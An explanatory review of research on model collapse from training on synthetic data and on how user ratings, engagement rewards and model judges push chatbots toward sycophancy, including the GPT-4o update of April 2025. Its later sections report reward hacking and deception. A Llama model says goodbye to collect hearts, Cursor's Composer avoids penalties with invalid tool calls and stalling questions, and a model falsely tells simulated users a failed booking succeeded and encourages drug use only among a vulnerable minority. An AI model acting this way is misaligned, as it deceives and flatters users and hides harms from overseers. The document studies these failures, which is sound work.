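The code of at least one published study of model collapse uses seeds in the same way, sending 64 identical prompts at a time with a single seed. In one generation of the study's released data, three-quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not claim that this explains the study's conclusions, and they did not check other studies. The fault can't explain the original OPT experiment, because beam search as normally used involves no random draws. Keisha and colleagues fixed their seeds, but whether that did any harm depends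 on how their software shared the random numbers among prompts.

Separate seeds did not make recursive training safe either. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied closely still drifted slowly, as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, and one of them, IBM's Granite, mostly produced strings of brackets and punctuation. The measure of variety stayed high for these three because their incoherent texts differed from one another.

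## Does recursive training do damage when real data is kept?

Developers rarely throw away their old data when they add synthetic data. Researchers agree that replacing the old data with synthetic data damages models over enough generations, but they disagree about what happens when developers keep the old data.

### Accumulating data puts a ceiling on the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two regimes in linear regression, which is simple enough to give exact formulas. A model learns d unknown weights from T examples. Each example's label is a weighted sum of its d inputs, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from real labels. It then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from.

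Let n be a model's place in the sequence, so that n = 1 is the model trained on real data. Its expected squared error, not counting noise that no model could predict, is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error has a ceiling when data accumulates.

The difference comes from how much of each batch's noise reaches the next model. When new data replaces the old, each model keeps all of the previous model's errors and adds a full new error. When data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so only 1/n of its error reaches the weights. Squaring that fraction gives the 1/n² in the formula.

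If the noise variance is 1 and there are 100 weights and 1,101 examples per batch, the first factor is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The table also includes an intermediate case in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time, to match the size of the accumulated dataset.

| Model in the sequence | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger datasets | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
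| 1st (real data) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10th | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100th | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

Larger synthetic datasets greatly slow the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it. Even then, the synthetic data does not help in this example, since the tenth model has a larger error than the first despite training on ten times as much data. If all ten batches had been real, its error would have been about 0.01.

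Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output raised the loss on the original data in every generation, while adding the output to them kept the loss level or lowered it. By the eighth generation of replacement, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means only the data used to train the first generation.

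Accumulating data worked less well for image models. When the team trained them on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly. Later models kept major differences between faces but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

### A small synthetic share can limit what more data achieves

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied linear regression, but they asked whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. With many more examples than weights, the error is approximately

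σ²d/N + p²c²

where N is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's labels and the correct ones, leaving out noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The error therefore has a floor, which disappears only if the synthetic share or the quality gap falls to zero.

According to the first version of the paper, a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to stop larger datasets from helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share eventually has this effect. But the floor depends on the square of the share, so it is very low when the share is small. The next table again uses 100 weights and a noise variance of 1, with c² = 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues class as very low quality.

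| Synthetic share | Error floor | Examples needed before the first term is as small as the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, a model with only 100 weights would need about 100 million examples before the floor made up half its error. These numbers don't carry over to language models, but they show that a floor can exist and still matter little until the dataset is very large.

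Giving synthetic examples less weight in training does not remove the error floor. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 weights, the best weight for the synthetic examples was close to zero, which nearly discards them. The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse when a model is very large relative to its dataset.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on text by having a small GPT-2 model write new versions of children's stories. Mixing these with the originals slowed the improvement from additional training data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowdown.

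### Why both results can be true

Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether the error grows from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues test whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. In the regression example, accumulating data fails only the second test, because the error stays between 0.1 and 0.164 however many batches the developer adds.

The two theories also make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the quality gap stays the same as the dataset grows, while the accumulation formula assumes that better-trained models generate better data. Under that formula, if every batch had 10,101 examples instead of 1,101, the ceiling would fall from 0.164 to 0.016. Developers replace old generators with better ones, which should lower the floor but would not remove mistakes that successive models share, such as a popular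 misconception.

Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing, so a web page containing a person's mistakes would count. Their theorem is about consistent errors, whether people or models made them. Web text has always contained such errors, and models have still improved with more of it, so a floor of this kind is not necessarily a practical problem.

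### When developers can't train on everything

Under accumulation, each model trains on all the data so far, which takes more compute with every generation. For *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. After nine synthetic batches, each as large as the original real dataset, only about a tenth of the sample is real, and that share keeps falling.

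The researchers tried this with simple statistical models and by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 language models. Performance declined faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and the researchers call the decline "slow and gradual rather than explosive". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the loss seems to stabilise in this setting, but that nobody has proved it.

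Kazdan and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss on real data when real data was scarce, but adding any amount raised it when real data was plentiful.

A fixed budget is probably the closest of these regimes to practice. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) collects published descriptions of how developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models have reused old data and added new web text. But developers favour pages with high quality scores rather than sampling at random, so the outcome depends partly on whether the quality classifier scores human or AI text higher.

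Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied how much human data is enough for a model that chooses among a fixed number of possible outputs and receives fresh human data in every round. They conclude that the ratio of human to synthetic data must be higher than earlier theory implied. Their proof guarantees that the model stays close to the human distribution if this ratio grows slightly faster than the number of outputs to the power of 2.5. Ignoring constants, a model with 100 possible outputs would need 100,000 human examples per synthetic one to meet that condition. The condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so a much lower ratio may work in practice.

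### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of which conflict with each other. They then made their own forecast for large models pretrained on web data, giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions.

| What "collapse" means | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
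| Error on real data grows without limit | Unlikely |
| Error is higher than with real data alone | No separate forecast |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No practical threat of total collapse |
| More data helps less than expected | Possible |
| Whole types of real data disappear or blur together | Expected, to an unknown extent |
| Rare material disappears | Expected, to an unknown extent |
| Invented material appears | No separate forecast |

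Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment, Alemohammad's team trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had prevented collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

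Some papers also switch between definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare material, but also prove that the error of a repeatedly fitted bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean rather than the missing extremes.

The forecast about variety includes only losses due to chance, not the faster damage from biased sampling or imperfect training. Under that assumption, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with web-sized datasets, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

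For deployed models, the loss of rare material is probably the biggest concern. A developer would notice if a model's error rose sharply and could go back to an earlier version, but a model can lose unusual facts or dialects without much change in its average score. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports uneven damage of this kind in Llama 3 8B, even though the synthetic data accumulated. On school mathematics, fine-tuning strengthened skills the model already had and weakened those it had barely learned.

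Invented material, such as the confident errors that Keisha and colleagues found, also matters, especially for products that answer factual questions. If the same amount of data improved models less, this would mainly affect developers, who would have to pay more for the same improvement.

The forecast is a judgement by researchers with a stake in the dispute, since Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the studies that favour accumulation. It also covers only pretraining, and keeping old web pages in the pretraining data does not protect a model from repeated fine-tuning on its own answers.

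### Tests with larger language models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are much closer to commercial models than the small ones in most earlier tests. The models had finished the main stage of pretraining. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens, either from an empty prompt or from the first few tokens of real documents, and then continued pretraining on its own output. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

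| Model | Start | Round 3, empty prompt | Round 3, 3-token prompt | Round 3, 64-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

Perplexity on the original pretraining data rose by 5–9%. Longer prompts from real text helped the 7B model's average score only slightly.

The control was one round of training on real text from the collection that the OLMo team had chosen for OLMo-2's next training stage. The 7B model scored 60.6 after a billion tokens of this text and 59.7 after a billion tokens of its own text. For the 13B model, the scores were 65.3 and 64.5. Both models therefore scored almost a point lower after training on their own text, though part of that gap may reflect the quality of the OLMo team's collection.

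Nakamura and colleagues then looked for the cause. GPT-4o chose the original pretraining text over text the 7B model generated from empty prompts in 86% of comparisons after the first round and 98% after the third. The variety of the synthetic text was not consistently related to the test scores. Keeping only a third of the text, chosen by the model's own perplexity, brought the 7B model's score close to its starting point after one round but never above it.

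The paper calls the result model collapse and describes it as inherent to this form of training. The term fits if collapse means any decline, but a model that loses one or two points is far from useless. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would level off. The new training data contained no real documents apart from the short prompts, so the experiment is closer to replacement than to accumulation, although the models had already learned from real text.

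*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) introduces collapsebench, software that runs the whole cycle of generating synthetic data, selecting from it and training on it, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. In its first tests of continual pretraining, accuracy fell consistently when the share of synthetic data was high. Selecting the synthetic data in a realistic way reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

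*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* reports that models pretrained from scratch also got worse as the synthetic share of their data rose. But most of the half-synthetic mixes that Niklaus and colleagues tested produced better models than the original pages alone, so how the synthetic text is generated evidently matters as well as its share.

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* also proposes changing only some tokens in human text and includes a proof that this keeps the error bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes that the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion in every generation, while in an experiment with GPT-2 the number fell only slightly. If the assumption held, most of the text would stay human anyway.

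### When models learn from one another

In most of these experiments, a model's output is used to train only its own successors, but text on the web comes from many different models. Vu and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning two copies of a Llama model with a billion parameters, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics. Both also trained on the same collection of books. In each of 15 further rounds, both models added generated text to a common pool, then trained on a mix of their original data and the pool.

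The table shows each model's loss, where lower is better. Its last three columns give the results after 15 rounds with different shares of synthetic data.

| Model and test | Start | 0% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
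| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With an even mix of real and synthetic data, each model improved on the other's subject and barely got worse at its own. The pool gave each model information that its own training data lacked. With synthetic data alone, the mathematics model lost much of its advantage in mathematics.

The models also became more alike. With an even mix, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 means identical. Without synthetic data, it fell slightly to 0.70. If this happens on the web, new models could learn more subjects from older ones while the differences between companies' models shrink.

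The experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because the two models started with deliberately different specialities. Commercial models are trained on many of the same web pages, so they probably gain less from training on one another's output. Vu and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on only 12,500 examples per round and added no new human data after the start.

### How checking turns decline into gain

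Some models improve by training on their own answers, as in reinforcement learning when a program checks a model's mathematics. This doesn't contradict the theory of collapse, because the program adds information about which answers are right.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good such a check must be. Suppose a model labels examples as one of two types and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share k of the correct examples and a share w of the wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after selection if

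(1 − p)k > pw

which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + w/k)

The theorem predicts that, with unlimited data, a new model trained on the selected examples is perfectly accurate below this limit and always wrong above it. Without a verifier, k and w are equal, so the limit is 50%.

For example, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 labels wrong is above that limit. If a verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, 360 correct and 180 wrong labels remain. Correct labels are now the majority, and the limit has risen to 75%. A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it rejects wrong labels more often than correct ones.

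The jump from always wrong to perfect depends on unlimited data and a very simple task. The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. A verifier that shares the generator's mistakes breaks this assumption, and more data won't help.

Feng and colleagues tested the approach by training a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. With one answer per problem, the model was correct to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was right for 60.4% of them. But when the model chose among the 50 by its own probabilities, its choice was right for only 19.2%.

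The model could therefore produce many more good answers than it could recognise. Choosing one candidate from 50 can supply up to about 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50) per problem. If the choice depends on the correct answer, the model didn't already have this information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* makes the same argument about an external verifier, which can be a person or a better model. Nakamura and colleagues likewise suspect that successful self-training depends on knowledge that people build into the process.

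A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, selecting summaries with Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2. Feng and colleagues found that a measure based on how often a verifier keeps good and bad examples predicted the results better than the verifier's general ability.

It is less clear when a model can check its own work. Probability alone failed on the eigenvalues and brought no gain for OLMo-2, but Llama 2's selection of its own summaries helped. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that self-checking can replace some of the real data that recursive training would otherwise need. Self-checking seems most promising when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, but a model that doesn't know a historical date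 gains little from judging its own guesses.

Checking also protects only what the verifier measures. A program that accepts every correct solution to a mathematical problem can keep a model accurate while its explanations become more alike.

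## How do users' ratings and chats bias the next model?

When people rate a chatbot's answers, they show which ones they like, whereas a program that checks mathematics tests whether answers are correct. The answers people like are usually also right. When they aren't, training on these ratings can make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users who need correcting.

### From a click to a reward

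In a side-by-side comparison, someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. RL needs scores for far more answers than people could ever compare, so developers train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every answer a score r such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If people choose answer A over answer B half the time, the two answers have the same score. If they choose A 55% of the time, A scores 0.2 higher than B, and if they choose A 73% of the time, it scores 1 higher.

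A thumbs-up or an emoji rates a single answer, so here the reward model predicts the reaction itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI chatbot. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate how likely an answer was to get one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe similar predictors for Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes.

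Usage also influences which model a company releases. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions to random groups of users and compares the groups' ratings and how often they come back. Repeatedly picking the winner favours whatever raises those measures, even if no rating enters the training data.

### What ratings miss

Users gave only one heart per thousand messages, so a few unusual moments represent all the rest. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them as a friendly way to end a chat. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up also often came at the end of a conversation, where flattering goodbyes are common. Users tended to leave the chatbot's early clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. The ratio of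 positive to negative reactions also differs between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the type of request without judging the answer.

Users can't judge everything they rate. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects usually doesn't know them, so a confident wrong answer may please them as much as a right one. Han and colleagues' reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

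Reward models trained on careful comparisons have related faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, most near the top of a public ranking. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced this bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity, but such a simple fix did not work for sycophancy.

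Users like some answers that later harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote whole romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe cases of the other kinds were rarer.

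In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending what Claude had written ("it wasn't me"), but a thumbs-up given earlier wouldn't reflect that regret. The comparison doesn't show that users were rating the harmful part, since people who ask for such help may click thumbs-up more often anyway.

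### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing one is unchanged, because it then makes up a smaller share of the total reward.

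OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the model and A/B tested the best few. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports this, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Results from OpenAI's offline tests were generally good too, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

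OpenAI says that some expert testers who tried the model by hand found its behaviour slightly "off", although they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees described a clearer warning to the newspaper, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

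The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately about unearned praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Users preferred HH in tests, but some later hated it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. The average user may have gone on liking it. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

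OpenAI's later, longer account is more cautious about the cause. It calls its assessment early and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have contributed to the shift when combined. It also says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a run of the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would be needed to separate the causes.

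The new signal may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, before the update that introduced the signal. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Something else must have made that version flatter its users, perhaps an earlier use of feedback.

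The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences increases agreement with false claims. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training maximises

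average reward − penalty weight × distance from the starting model

The penalty stops the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. With perfect training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

When a user states something false, a starting model might be equally likely to agree or disagree. If agreeing answers get 0.2 more reward and the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 88%.

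When raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a reward model learns a reward difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Nearly neutral raters can therefore produce a model that agrees almost 90% of the time.

The starting model matters as well. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training, with the same penalty weight.

| Agreeing answers at the start | If agreement earns 0.2 more | If correction earns 0.2 more |
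|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |

A model that almost never agrees with falsehoods is fairly safe from becoming sycophantic, and a reward that favours correction reduces sycophancy as efficiently as one that favours agreement increases it. In general, training increases agreement when agreement is positively correlated with e^(reward / penalty weight) across the starting model's own answers. When the penalty is strong, the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers are enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall, but when it is weak, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the result. The rule applies to any behaviour and any reward, including rewards that don't come from user feedback, such as the one OpenAI designed that led to ChatGPT's goblins.

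Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

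The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, so real training may not reach the 88% limit. The theory also suggests reducing the reward for agreeing with false claims by just enough to cancel the advantage, which would be 0.2 in the example above. The developer would need to reliably recognise both the false claim and the agreement, and the researchers have not tested this correction in a full training run.

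### Are human raters to blame?

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to people's preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public datasets of such preferences and found that they favoured agreement only weakly. The study counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it. A language model graded each answer from 0, a strong challenge to the user, to 6, explicit validation. In two checks, its judgement on whether an answer was sycophantic matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time.

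The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative. The gap is the first column minus the third, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers judging as if they were the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
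| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when agreeing was correct. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

Small gaps in the preference data don't guarantee a small effect after training. Leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. If the answers differed only in how agreeable they were, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn 59% into a reward difference of 0.36, larger than the one in the example that ended at 88%. This comparison is rough because real pairs differ in many other ways.

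The stronger defence of the raters is that they mostly rewarded agreement with true claims. A reward model trained on their ratings could still learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it by training a model on the three datasets.

The datasets also differ sharply on prompts where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who wrote the prompt reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they share the mistake in it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up. But the three datasets also contain different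 questions and answers, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is true.

On balance, human raters seem to contribute to sycophancy, and the way a developer collects ratings affects how much. The risk seems highest when users rate replies to their own opinions.

### When a model does the judging

Shapira and colleagues say their results support replacing human preferences with explicit rules or oversight by models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that model judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions.

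The researchers started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with an AI and chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each value. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

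For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to favour the opposites and 37.89% with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two groups is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Twenty values chosen at random, by contrast, had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that well-meant criteria can encourage inappropriate agreement, but not that they usually do.

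A chatbot can also become more agreeable without new training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. So when a chatbot with a memory feature flatters someone, the stored profile may be partly responsible. If the developer later trains on that chat, the next model could learn the same flattery.

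### Rewards from what users do

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using their heart predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
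| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts was a rise from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The model earned them by becoming more cheerful and asking about half as many follow-up questions. It also exploited users' habit of ending a chat with a heart. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted.

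The character chatbots had a similar failure on a larger scale. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues released eight new versions after the public launch, and all but version 12 increased engagement. Version 12's answers beat the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal chats. After its release, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the first reward model, and from then on treated win rates above 65% as a warning.

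Nie and colleagues also judged predictors of clicks and continued chats unsuitable as direct rewards in RL. They use the predictors to help choose among candidate answers for fine-tuning, which limits how much training can exploit the predictors' errors. Comparisons by trained annotators supply the main reward. The team still measures success by engagement, though, so a chatbot that people find hard to leave would count as an improvement.

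*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model in the editor Cursor that can be updated from user interactions every five hours. In each cycle, its developers collect billions of tokens from these interactions, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model's weights and test the model before release. In A/B tests, this increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

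An earlier model that suggests code as the user types went through cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Whether users keep the code is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because they have had time to find out if it works.

Composer nevertheless learned two ways to cheat. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed and corrected both problems.

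They argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for broken code, but their complaints are a weaker safeguard against flattery, which users may reward for a long time before anyone objects.

### When chats become training data

Companies can also train on the conversations themselves. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI could use ordinary ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user opted out, but it excluded business accounts by default. If someone who had opted out clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation.

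Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. That month, it began asking people on its free and paid personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the permission already switched on. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change applied to new and resumed chats, but not to business customers.

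Terms like these skew the data towards personal use. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, so the chats that companies are freest to use include many in which a user's approval is a poor guide to whether the response was good.

A stored chat also contains the old model's replies, which can influence new answers because a model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues use real conversations as prompts and have their models write new final answers. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. The team now cleans the old replies before training, removing overused phrases and repairing broken formatting.

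### Models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users, because it would be unethical to let a chatbot practise manipulation on real people. They started from a small Llama model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

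In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and gave good ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage them.

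In the most worrying result, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions while behaving well with nearly everyone else. This behaviour would barely show in an average rating, and a reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

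The researchers mixed safety examples into the training, which reduced the behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

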